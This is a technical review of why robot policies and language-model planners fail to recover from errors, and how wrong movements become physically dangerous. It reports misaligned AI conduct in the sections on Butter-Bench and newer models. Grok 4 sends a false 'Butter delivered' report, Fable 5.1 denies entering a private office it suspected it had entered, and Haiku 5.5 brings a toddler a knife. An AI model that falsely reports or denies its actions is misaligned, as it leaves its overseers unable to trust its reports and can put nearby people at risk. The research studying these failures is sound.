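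Repeating a failed action is still often sensible, depending on how likely each attempt is to succeed and how likely it is to make the scene worse. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, makes the scene worse with probability w, and otherwise changes nothing. A robot that keeps trying then succeeds before it makes anything worse with probability s / (s + w). As an illustration, s might be 0.3 and w 0.05 for a bowl that is still in place, which gives 86%. For a carton on its side that the robot tries to grasp as if it were upright, s might be 0.02 and w 0.1, which gives 17%, so retrying would usually make the scene worse. Allowing more attempts wouldn't raise that figure, because the formula already assumes the robot keeps trying and depends only on the ratio of s to w.

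### No record of the plan

Many policies have no way to track their progress through a task. In one BEHAVIOR task, the robot picks up a radio, switches it on and puts it back. Images of the robot holding the radio look almost identical at the start and end of the task, so a policy that sees only the current image may put the radio down before switching it on. Larchenko and colleagues therefore had their model estimate the current stage of the task, smoothed the estimates by majority vote and fed the result back to the model as an input.

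In *What Actually Matters?*, Hammele, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested how much this record helps a policy that builds on the winning entry. They restarted the policy from saved points in its own runs, once with the stage estimate and once without it. Leaving it out lowered the share of the task's goals that the robot achieved by 5 percentage points.

*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a student's account of another entry to the contest, describes a robot that would carry a box to the garage and leave again without putting it down. Halfway through a doorway, it might start to open the door it was already passing through and collide with it. The entry scored 1.78% overall, against 26% for the winner, so these are observations of a weak policy. They still show how a robot can make an error even when its grasp hasn't failed, because its next action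 belongs to a different moment in the task.

A policy's lack of memory makes mishaps worse. An image of a bowl on its side does not show whether the robot has just knocked it over or has already tried to grasp it five times. Without a record of its attempts, the policy has no basis for giving up on a grasp that keeps failing.

### Continuing the current motion

The same team noticed early on that the policy's error on held-out demonstrations kept falling while the robot hardly did anything useful. It mostly jittered in place, with an occasional violent jerk. The policy had learned to predict the next movement from the robot's joint positions by continuing the current motion. That works on recordings, where the arm is usually already moving, but it gives the robot no way to start a motion.

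Training rewards the shortcut of continuing the current motion because demonstrations contain few changes of motion. As a rough example, a one-minute demonstration at 30 steps per second has 1,800 steps. If the person starts, stops or changes direction 15 times, a policy that always continues the current motion is badly wrong at fewer than 1% of the steps. Those steps include the ones that matter most after an error, when the robot should stop lifting and go back.

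The shortcut would also explain why a robot carries an empty gripper to its target, since the joints are in nearly the same position whether or not the grasp worked. This is an inference, because the student's team saw a robot that could not start moving and did not test whether the same policy ignored missed grasps.

To break the habit, the team hid the joint positions in 60% of the training examples at first and in fewer later on, so that the policy had to use the camera images. Removing joint positions altogether makes at least some policies fail. In *Openpi Comet*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who came second in the 2025 contest, removed them for the radio task, and the success rate fell from 30% to zero.

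### How long to commit to a chunk

A robot that carries out actions in chunks keeps acting on an old image until the chunk ends, which should matter most just after an error. Liu and colleagues had the robot carry out between 4 and 32 movements before using a new image. Recovery rates fell as the number of movements rose in all four groups of tasks, usually most steeply toward the high end of that range.

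At LIBERO's 20 steps per second, a chunk of 32 movements lasts 1.6 seconds. If an error occurs at a random moment, the robot keeps acting on images from before the error for an average of 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for chunks of four. A hand moving at 25 centimeters per second travels 2.5 centimeters in 0.1 seconds and 20 centimeters in 0.8 seconds, which is enough to knock over a second object in a cluttered kitchen.

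Liu and colleagues write that the policies predict a fixed eight movements at a time, so it is unclear how the robots in the test could carry out 32 movements without a new prediction.

Results from the BEHAVIOR Challenge seem to contradict this finding. The student's team first had the policy predict at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions. When the robot instead carried out 50 movements, about two seconds' worth, before looking again, overall performance tripled and navigation success rose from roughly 30% to 100%. On the radio task, Qu and colleagues also got 0% with averaging and 25% when the robot carried out chunks of 50 movements. Chunks of 8, 16 and 32 gave 0%, 10% and 30%, so 32 did best, although its lead over 50 is small for a single task.

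Hammele and colleagues ran the broadest test, covering all 100 tasks of the 2026 contest. Their policy normally carries out 26 predicted movements at a time, which takes two thirds of a second. Cutting the number to 13 lowered the policy's score of 0.39 by 0.16 and lengthened the average run by 752 steps. Raising it to 30 made no detectable difference. They suspect that when the policy carries out fewer movements at a time, it switches strategies between predictions, such as reaching with the left hand and then with the right.

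Much of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. LIBERO-Recover starts every trial just after something has gone wrong. The BEHAVIOR scores cover whole tasks that last several minutes, and for most of that time nothing unexpected happens. When nothing has gone wrong, a long chunk makes up for short memory by holding the robot to one plan, as Zeng and colleagues argue. After an error, sticking to that plan does harm because it is out of date.

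The comparisons also differ, because the student's team compared long chunks with averaging predictions at every step rather than with short chunks. If one prediction goes left around an obstacle and the next goes right, their average goes straight into it. The navigation result may therefore reflect the effects of averaging more than those of frequent looking.

If this explanation is right, chunks should be long while the scene matches expectations and short as soon as it does not. Testing one policy at several chunk lengths, both before and after an error, would show whether it is, but none of these teams reports such a test. A robot would also have to notice the error before it could switch to shorter chunks.

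### Training on failures

If policies fail after errors because they have never seen such situations, training them on demonstrations of recovery should help. Liu and colleagues had four people steer the simulated robot out of 413 failure states, which produced 3,184 demonstrations. They trained two policies on a mix of these and the original demonstrations, and excluded the 413 states from the test.

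| | Recovery before | Recovery after | Ordinary tasks before | Ordinary tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

The paper's text gives 20.8% as OpenVLA-OFT's starting point, but the four results in its table average 23.0%. Using that average reduces the gain from 4.6 points to 2.4. For both policies, recovery improved slightly on the benchmark's scenarios, while success on ordinary tasks barely changed.

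Liu and colleagues interpret this as a transfer gap: a policy can learn to act from a given failure state and still not recover from its own errors during a normal run. They may be right, but these numbers are weak evidence for it because ordinary tasks left little room for improvement. If errors in ordinary runs are as hard to recover from as those in the benchmark, GR00T's failure rate of 13.5% implies that about 16% of its runs contain such an error. Raising the recovery rate from 17.8% to 21.2% should then turn about 0.6% of all runs from failures into successes, which is close to the actual gain of 0.7 points. For OpenVLA-OFT, the expected gain is only about 0.1 points, far too small to detect reliably. The bigger disappointment is that thousands of recovery demonstrations improved recovery itself so little.

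Liu and colleagues also tested whether giving the policy earlier images helps it recover. According to the main text, they showed it the first image of the task so that it could compare the current scene with the intended one, and the recovery rate rose to 18.9% for GR00T and 26.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. The appendix, however, says these versions received both the eight preceding images and the recovery training. If so, adding the images to the recovery training raised OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate by 1.4 points and lowered GR00T's by 2.3. It is therefore unclear from this experiment how much memory contributes, although there are good reasons to expect it to matter.

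Some models learn to predict how a scene will develop as well as which movement to make. In principle, such a model could predict that reaching for the cheese will push the bowl. The two models of this kind in the test, Wan2-Policy and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy, had the most consistent recovery rates across tasks, and Liu and colleagues suggest that learning about the consequences of actions may be the reason. But they also note that a policy that fails almost everywhere counts as consistent, and the two models' average recovery rates were only about 13% and 10%, compared with 18% to 24% for the other four.

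### Retries nobody demonstrated

Some policies recover from errors in ways that none of their training demonstrations showed. After training on 22 household tasks, the student's robot would back away from an object it had failed to grasp, change its position and try again. It also adjusted its angle and retried after hitting a door frame.

Larchenko and colleagues saw the same thing in 2025. Their policies trained on a single task never recovered, but the same architecture trained on all 50 tasks sometimes opened its gripper after a miss or picked up objects it had dropped. They call this a key factor in improving the model, but also write that recoveries from a closed gripper were rare and hardly raised the overall success rate.

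A year later, in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 100 tasks, again without recovery examples. This policy tried to recover more often and with less hesitation, and often managed to continue. In one run it dropped a beetroot, picked it up and went on. In another it had put a trash bin down too early, so it placed a can directly in the bin and skipped the usual step of picking the bin up first. In the second example, the policy changed the order of the task to suit the situation rather than just repeating an action.

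The likely explanation is that broad training makes fewer situations out of distribution. A beetroot on the floor is unfamiliar to a policy that has only seen beetroots on a counter, but much less so to one that has also learned to clear toys and trash off the floor. No one has to demonstrate the recovery if another task already contains most of it. This also helps reconcile the retries with the low rates in LIBERO-Recover, whose policies learned from a much narrower set of tabletop demonstrations.

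All three accounts describe retries that people noticed while watching recordings, but none reports how often the robots tried to recover or how often they succeeded. The 2026 policy also had longer training and several technical improvements, so its progress can't be credited to the additional tasks alone. On ten tasks that the team reviewed in both years, complete successes rose from 20% to 36%, but the number of failures due to clumsy handling did not fall. Larchenko and colleagues think this is because the policy now reaches the difficult grasps more often. They still report that a single failed grasp ends many runs.

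Most of the examples are also easier cases. A dropped beetroot or a missed grasp leaves the rest of the scene intact, and a policy can respond with a movement it knows from elsewhere. None of these retries required the robot to clear an obstacle first, as the glass against the plate would.

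## How a language-model planner builds on a failed step

A language-model planner often chooses the next subtask using both camera images and a log of the steps so far. In the kitchen, such a planner might sensibly respond to the glass lying against the plate with the subtask "move the glass aside". Suppose the gripper squeezes too hard and the glass breaks on the counter. If the planner logs "glass moved aside" anyway, its next subtask may be to wipe up the water, and the robot would then push a cloth through broken glass next to a person drying cutlery.

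The robot may wipe the counter as planned, but the log still wrongly lists the counter as clear, and every later subtask that assumes a clear counter relies on the same error. A movement policy that carries an empty gripper to a plate has also failed to check its last action, but that error usually lasts seconds, while a false log entry can last for the rest of the task.

Some logs record commands rather than results, so a failed step can leave a false entry. *IS-Bench*, a simulated test of household safety by Lu, Chen and colleagues, adds each action to the planner's history once the simulator has executed it. That is harmless if every action has a fixed effect, as in the paper's formal model, but a real gripper can complete the movement and leave the glass where it was. A planner that checks the camera image can still misread it, for example by missing clear shards on a wet counter. As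 an illustration, if one step in ten fails and the planner overlooks one failure in five, a 15-step task has a 26% chance of at least one false entry.

### Errors in the history

Past errors can also make a language model more error-prone in later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of a set of common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

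All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. If accuracy per turn stayed constant at p, half of the runs would still be free of mistakes after ln(0.5)/ln(p) turns, or 69 turns at 99% accuracy. Accuracy must therefore have dropped well below its starting level.

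To find out why models lose accuracy over long conversations, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with made-up ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is fully correct, any loss of accuracy comes from the length of the conversation alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost almost no accuracy in that case. But even these models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

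Removing earlier turns from the history reduced the effect, while instructing the model to check its answers did not fully eliminate it. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. But neither remedy fully carries over to a robot. Shortening the history can delete the only record that a glass broke. Reasoning helps in the arithmetic task because the conversation contains the dictionary and the words, which are all the model needs to recompute the answer. A planner can't tell from its own commands whether the glass moved, so it has to look again.

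### A wrong value that persists

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) split a similar task into parts to see which fail. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records while its own answers stayed in its history. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or report that the code had appeared before.

In 20 runs, the count was right at all 8,000 steps, and copying and adding stayed roughly stable. Recognizing repeated codes got worse. The chance of a first mistake rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The rise remained when Serval looked only at steps with an error-free history, so self-conditioning is probably not the whole explanation, but that comparison is based on very few errors.

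The count resembles a robot's completion log because each entry builds on the one before. Serval raised the count by 10 at a single step, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. The model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs when a line stating the true count came before every later message.

Serval then made the task harder by inserting irrelevant text before every record. Over 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. No runs went wrong when each message also restated the true count, but 19 did when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, five never recovered, one recovered only briefly, four recovered but later went wrong again, and four stayed correct to the end. In the remaining run, the error came too late to tell.

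Notes listing the codes that had already appeared reduced mistakes about repeats but disrupted the count in every run. Someone who adds notes to a planner's prompt to fix one weakness should therefore check whether the planner still tracks completed steps accurately.

These results come from one small model whose instructions were to carry the count forward. The reminders came from a script that always had the right number. A robot has no such script, so its software has to detect the shards on the counter before it can remind the planner about them.

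### Butter-Bench

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a real robot in an office. The robot, a TurtleBot 4, has wheels, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The model picks one action at a time, such as driving to a point on a map, taking a photo or sending a message. Each model made five attempts at each of six tasks related to delivering butter. For comparison, three people controlled the robot with the same tools. The table gives success rates in percent for all six tasks together and for the two that depend most on checking the situation.

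| | All six tasks | Notice that the recipient has moved | Wait for confirmed pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans | 95 | 100 | 67 |

With five attempts per task, a score of 20% is a single success, so the ranking of the models means little. But the gap between the models and the humans is much too large to be due to chance.

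In one run on a real robot, Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and started docking six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking the butter. Its report of completion was false, or at best unchecked. In its one successful run on this task, Claude Opus 4.1 told the recipient it would leave once they had taken the butter, and then waited.

The best-known episode happened while the team was developing the test. The battery was running low and the charging dock had malfunctioned, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the instruction to dock. At first it reported the timeout and a battery level of 19%, and recommended that a person check the dock. After about 20 failed attempts, it was writing pages of mock error messages, a request for a robot exorcism, a therapy session and a musical about docking. The model numbered the attempts in its replies, so the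 earlier attempts were probably still in its history. That would fit self-conditioning, but this was one run with no control.

The text did no physical harm, and even the musical included the correct battery level and the fact that docking had failed. A calm but false report of "delivered" is more dangerous for a robot's later steps, because it gives the planner no sign that the delivery failed. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

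In a less famous incident that did involve physical danger, a model drove the robot closer to a staircase to photograph it as a warning to the team, and the model's imprecise movements took the robot over the edge.

### Newer models

The models tested in Butter-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at some of the skills it requires. In *Blueprint-Bench 2*, also from Andon Labs, models draw floor plans from photographs of apartments, and Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score of 0.586.

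Progress in checking outcomes is less even. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models steered a four-legged robot. In one task, the robot turned less than the model commanded, and the model had to notice this in the next image and correct it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 percentage points higher on this task than Opus 4.6. But when invisible walls blocked the direct path and the model had to change its plan, the score fell from 15% with Opus 4.6 to 3% with Opus 4.7.

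Physical steps still fail often, so a planner for a humanoid robot has many failures to record correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that every model walked a simulated humanoid to its goal in every navigation trial, but the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in only 61 of 100 trials across ten tasks. The models together made 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher and got only five dishes into the rack.

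A planner can also misreport a step when it has good reason to believe the report is false. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five current Claude models control of a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models almost always behaved well in written versions of the same situations, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The scenarios were designed to bring out failures, so these are not everyday rates. Better vision alone would not correct the log if a planner leaves out what it already suspects.

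### Precautions before and after a risky step

Even with an accurate log, a planner has to recognize when the next step is risky. IS-Bench tests this in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks. About a quarter of the risks require a precaution before a risky step, such as wiping a dirty plate before putting an apple on it. The rest require one afterwards, such as turning off the stove. The table gives results in percent for three planners that received only a general reminder to consider hazards. The last two columns show the share of required precautions they took.

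| | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Precautions before | Precautions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 90.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 82.4 |

When the prompt told the planners to list the risks first, GPT-4o took 44.8% of the precautions needed before risky steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 62.9%. But with that prompt GPT-4o completed only 53.8% of its tasks, and its rate of safe completion did not improve. When the prompt stated the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o took 94.1% of the precautions needed before risky steps. These planners could therefore carry out most precautions but often failed to identify when they were needed. They are old models, and current ones may do better.

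Lu and colleagues suggest that precautions after a step are easier than those before it because the planner can derive them from its log. An entry for turning on the stove implies that the stove must later be turned off, whereas noticing an oil bottle on the burner requires examining the scene carefully. If so, the planners did best where they could rely on the log, which is also where a false entry would do the most damage. If the gripper slips off the knob but the planner logs "stove turned off", nothing in the log will prompt it to try again. IS-Bench does not measure the effect of such false entries because it assumes that actions have their intended effects.

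In the kitchen, checking the counter for glass before wiping it is a precaution of the kind these planners usually missed.

### When the planner never sees an object

One way to prevent faulty plans is to take part of the planning away from the language model. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a model first explores the scene and collects facts, such as that the apple is in the fridge. A search program then builds the plan using formal rules that state what must be true before each action and what the action changes. These rules prevent the plan from including, for example, a step that takes an apple out of a closed fridge.

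The system also records an object's location only after seeing the object from several viewpoints or interacting with it successfully, and it records an action's effects only if the action succeeded. This should keep it from recording many failed steps as complete, but it relies on the simulator to report whether each action succeeded, and no such report is available in a real kitchen.

The system completed between 90.3% and 99.5% of tasks on two simulated household benchmarks with Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. The largest model completed only 62.5% of tasks on one benchmark and 26.9% on the other when it chose each action directly from the images.

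Albinhassan and colleagues traced each remaining failure to the earliest stage that made success impossible. On VirtualHome, 2.3% of tasks failed because the collected facts were wrong or incomplete, which accounts for nearly all the failures there. On ALFWorld, the figure was 4.5%, and only another 1.0% failed after the system had collected usable facts. Typically, the model overlooked a small object, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop. The object was then missing from the starting facts, so the search program could not use it in a plan.

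If the robot overlooks a fork it needs, the task usually just fails. Overlooking a shard of glass is more dangerous because the robot doesn't need the glass, so the plan to wipe the counter still satisfies every formal rule. The system also doesn't revise a plan once it has started to carry it out.

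## How a wrong movement becomes dangerous

Research on robot policies mostly measures whether a movement was wrong. How dangerous a wrong movement is depends on how hard the robot pushes, how fast and heavy it is, whether it can stay upright, and what is around it, and an error rate includes none of these.

### Pushing against an obstacle

The low-level controller pushes harder the further a joint lags behind its target, so the gripper acts roughly like a spring. Its force is approximately F = K·x, where K is the stiffness and x is the gap between the commanded and actual positions.

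Suppose the stiffness K is 1,000 newtons per meter (an illustrative value) and the gripper pins someone's hand against the sink. The gripper is stuck, but its target keeps moving at 0.25 meters per second. After 0.2 seconds, the gap between the gripper and its target is 5 centimeters and the force is 50 newtons. After 0.56 seconds, the force is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. A policy like π0.7 can spend half a second on one action chunk, and by then the force is 125 newtons.

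Whether the gripper then presses harder depends on how the policy specifies its movements. If the next chunk of actions starts from the gripper's actual position, the gap between its intended and actual positions closes and the force drops. If the chunk continues along the intended path, the force keeps rising until the motors reach their maximum torque. New images may not help much, since a gripper that presses hard can look the same as one that presses lightly.

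The gap also stores energy, equal to ½Kx². At 10 centimeters this is 5 joules. If the obstacle suddenly gives way, as when a glass breaks, some of that energy accelerates the arm. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) warns against relying here on passivity, a standard guarantee that a controller never generates unlimited energy. A passive robot can still release a lot of stored energy in a short, dangerous burst. Lower stiffness reduces both the force and the stored energy, but also makes movements less accurate.

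### Speed and mass

A moving mass has kinetic energy of ½mv², so doubling its speed quadruples its energy. A 10-kilogram mass has 5 joules at 1 meter per second and about 0.3 joules at 0.25 meters per second.

How much of this energy goes into a person's body depends on whether the body part can move away. Zanella and colleagues derive the amount by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the soft tissue:

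1. A robot of mass m_R moves at speed v and hits a resting body part of mass m_H.
2. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, m_R·v / (m_R + m_H).
3. The kinetic energy lost up to that moment is ½ · m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H) · v². It is now in the compressed tissue, and the force is at its peak.
4. If the body part is trapped, it cannot move away, and the tissue has to absorb the full ½m_R·v².

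The table applies this to a 10-kilogram robot that hits a forearm. It uses a forearm mass of 2 kilograms, as the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 does, and an assumed stiffness of 40 newtons per millimeter of compression.

| Speed | Forearm free to move | Forearm trapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.83 J, 258 N | 5.0 J, 632 N |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.21 J, 129 N | 1.25 J, 316 N |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.05 J, 65 N | 0.31 J, 158 N |

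The trapped forearm absorbs six times as much energy, and the peak force is almost two and a half times as high, although the robot moves identically until contact.

In this model the force peaks 10 to 25 milliseconds after first contact. One step of π0.7 takes 20 milliseconds, so a policy has no time to react. Even robots that stop when they detect contact are too slow to reduce the first spike much, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). Stopping mainly limits how hard the robot presses afterwards.

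The masses in the formula are effective masses, meaning the inertia that takes part in the collision. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so a robot that picks up a full pot hits harder at the same speed. Zanella and colleagues point out that the true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact, and that the estimate can be too low or too high. For a standing person's thigh, the specification uses 75 kilograms, the mass of the whole body, because the leg cannot recoil.

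### Losing balance

A robot on a wide wheeled base normally stays upright without software control, but a walking robot behaves more like an upside-down pendulum, and any lean grows unless a controller corrects it. If the center of mass is 90 centimeters above the ground, an uncorrected lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds. The balance controller therefore has to respond quickly and forcefully, without waiting for the policy's next action chunk.

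The balance controller's corrections depend on which foot is carrying the weight. Suppose the robot's foot slips on water spilled from the glass, or a sensor registers ground contact while the foot is still in the air. The controller then applies forces that suit a firmly planted foot. The leg meets no resistance and shoots out, and the robot has to take a fast step to catch itself. To stop a sideways drift of 0.5 meters per second, the foot has to land about 15 centimeters further out within a few tenths of a second. Some controllers also swing the arms, and whatever the gripper is holding, to keep balance. These movements can hit a bystander even though neither the planner nor the policy commanded them.

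If the correction fails, the robot falls, and cutting the power at that point only makes the fall certain. A 60-kilogram robot whose center of mass drops by 70 centimeters releases about 410 joules, more than 80 times the energy of the 10-kilogram robot moving at 1 meter per second.

These numbers come from basic mechanics. They show how bad a lost foothold can be, but not how often a manipulation error leads to one.

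### An ordinary movement in a changed scene

An error can also make the surroundings dangerous while the robot's movements stay normal. Wiping a counter becomes dangerous when there is broken glass on it, as does reaching across the stove when the pan is hot or lowering a heavy pot when someone reaches underneath it.

The same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, so Ma and colleagues argue that checking an action before it runs, or certifying a policy once, cannot be enough.

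A small difference in contact height can decide whether a glass on a counter slides or tips over when a gripper slowly pushes it. The glass slides if the contact is below a height of r/μ and tips if it is above, where r is the radius of the base and μ is the friction coefficient between glass and counter. With a radius of 3 centimeters and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the boundary is at 10 centimeters, so a push at 9 centimeters moves the glass aside and one at 11 centimeters knocks it over. If the counter is wet and μ falls to 0.2, the boundary rises to 15 centimeters, above the rim of many glasses. The push at 11 centimeters then slides the glass, possibly over the edge of the counter. A camera doesn't measure friction, so the policy may receive almost the same image in both cases.

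Ma and colleagues' conclusion is still too strong for some hazards, because an engineer can check an action against the worst physical state. Zanella and colleagues show that a speed limit calculated for a trapped body part also holds when the body part is free. The robot then moves more slowly than it usually needs to, but nobody has to know in advance whether a hand will be trapped. Other hazards, such as spilling boiling water on someone, have no such safe limit.

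*Failing Gracefully* proposes a way to include such differences when a robot plans its path. The method assumes that something will go wrong at some point and multiplies the probability that the failure harms a given person or object by the severity of the harm. It does this separately for the robot's body, the object it carries and that object's contents. Hot coffee and iced water may be equally likely to spill on someone, but the coffee gets a higher severity.

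In a test of this idea, a simulated arm carried an object along four paths above a table, with a 25% chance of dropping it in each run. Some of the objects below had a severity of 10 and others had a severity of 2. The path with the lowest predicted harm also caused the least harm in the simulation, but its movement cost was 53% higher than the most efficient path's. The predictions were less reliable for the other paths. Two of them had almost the same predicted harm (0.35 and 0.36), but their measured averages were 3.33 and 0.40. The method estimates what a falling object will hit from the overlap of shapes seen from above, which ignores bouncing and rolling. Chance may also have contributed to the mismatch, since 60 runs per path give only about 15 drops.

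### Moving on an old picture

Delay makes all of these dangers worse. A robot moving at 0.5 meters per second travels a meter if it carries out two seconds of movements without using a new image. Some policies in the BEHAVIOR Challenge carried out about two seconds of movements at a time. In the example of the pinned hand, two seconds at 0.25 meters per second would open a gap of 50 centimeters and raise the force to 500 newtons, if the motors are strong enough.

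People also move in the meantime. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives the specification's formula for the distance a robot has to keep from a person, which adds how far both travel during the reaction time, the robot's stopping distance, and allowances for sensor errors. Unless sensors measure the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 meters per second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a meter.

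With a reaction time of two seconds, the person covers 3.2 meters and the robot 1 meter, so the robot would need more than 4 meters of clearance before it starts to brake. The last movements of a π0.7 chunk can be based on images three quarters of a second old, which would require about 1.6 meters of clearance at the same speeds. The person drying cutlery in our kitchen is an arm's length away. A robot that works this close to people can't rely on the policy's images to keep its distance. It needs a faster sensor, or it has to move slowly and gently enough that a collision does no harm.

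### What the contact limits assume

In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications, and included the numerical limits from ISO/TS 15066 on how hard a robot may touch a person. As Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the limits cover force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. The limits distinguish quasi-static contact, which clamps a body part, from transient contact, a brief impact from which the body part can recoil.

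The quasi-static force limit for hands and fingers is 140 newtons, according to the gripper manufacturer Robotiq. For transient contact, which lasts less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice that, or 280 newtons. The annex with these values is not binding, but the standard requires force and pressure measurements where a robot may touch people.

The limits come mainly from a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Since pain usually starts before injury, this is a cautious standard for blunt contact. People differ, though, and in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the official limits, while the most participants could bear was above them. The doubling of the limits for brief impacts was originally based on estimates. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*,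 from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, reports that impact experiments have since tested those values and that the next revision will take the results into account.

Moving slowly does not guarantee that a robot stays within the force limits. *A General Safety Framework* criticizes a mode in the final draft of the standard that treats any contact below 0.25 meters per second as safe, because heavy robots can exceed the limits even at that speed. For example, the force of 158 newtons on the trapped forearm in the table above is already over the limit for a hand. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) calculates that its robot arm can exceed 280 newtons at 0.5 meters per second in some postures.

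A robot that has just made an error in a kitchen can violate several assumptions behind these limits:

- **The contact is blunt.** The tabulated forces assume a contact area of up to about one square centimeter, and the specification forbids sharp shapes on the robot. A glass edge that touches skin over one square millimeter with a force of 10 newtons produces 1,000 newtons per square centimeter. The force is a fourteenth of the limit for a hand, but the pressure is that of a needle.
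- **The body part can recoil.** Only then does the doubled limit apply. For the forearm in the table, being trapped halves the allowed force and also raises the force at any given speed, so the highest permissible speed falls to about a fifth.
- **The load is harmless, and the people are adults at work.** ISO (2025) excludes household products, places open to the public, and loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acids. A pot of boiling water in a family kitchen is well outside its scope.
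- **Someone can predict where contact will occur.** Hartmann and colleagues note that engineers have to choose the critical points for measurement from experience. This works for a robot that repeats a fixed path. After an error, a learned policy may take a path that nobody has measured.

The limits are still useful for a household robot as an upper bound on how hard it should press a blunt surface against someone. But a robot holding broken glass could stay within all of them and still cut someone.

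### Measuring safe completion: LIBERO-Safety

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether policies can complete tasks without dangerous contact. The benchmark has 7,603 simulated scenes and 75 tasks in five groups. Four groups involve movement: grasping objects in a suitable place, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding a human hand that holds an object. The fifth tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. Each group has three levels of difficulty, and the hardest uses situations absent from the benchmark's training data, such as new obstacles or hand positions.

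A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without breaking a safety rule, for instance by touching a protected object or squeezing a hand too hard. Any violation ends the run immediately. Cui and colleagues also report how many runs end in a collision, how long runs take and how smoothly the robot moves.

Eight VLAs were trained on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, which a motion planner generated from a few key positions set by people. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in about 64% of runs on average across the four movement groups and three levels. Its success rate ranged from 89% on one level of working with a person to 35% when it had to grasp objects in unfamiliar orientations. The original OpenVLA averaged about 8%. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, the best policies succeed almost every time.

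These results for π0.5 show that the training data made a large difference to safety. The last column covers runs that ended in neither success nor collision.

| Training on top of the general model | Success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 75.7% | 23.6% |
| Demonstrations without obstacles | 18.7% | 60.3% | 21.0% |
| Collision-free demonstrations around obstacles | 51.3% | 10.0% | 38.7% |

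The bottom row comes from the hardest level of the hand-avoidance task, and the other two rows may cover a different mix of tasks, so only the large differences matter. A policy that learned the task in scenes without obstacles still collides in most runs. After safety training, the most common kind of failure is harmless. The robot hesitates until time runs out, gets its arm stuck in an awkward position, or picks up the wrong object.

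Another test is closer to the situation after an error, because a robot that knocks something over also changes where objects are, though in a much less orderly way than the test did. When Cui and colleagues changed the positions of objects on the table, π0.5's success rate barely changed, from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%.
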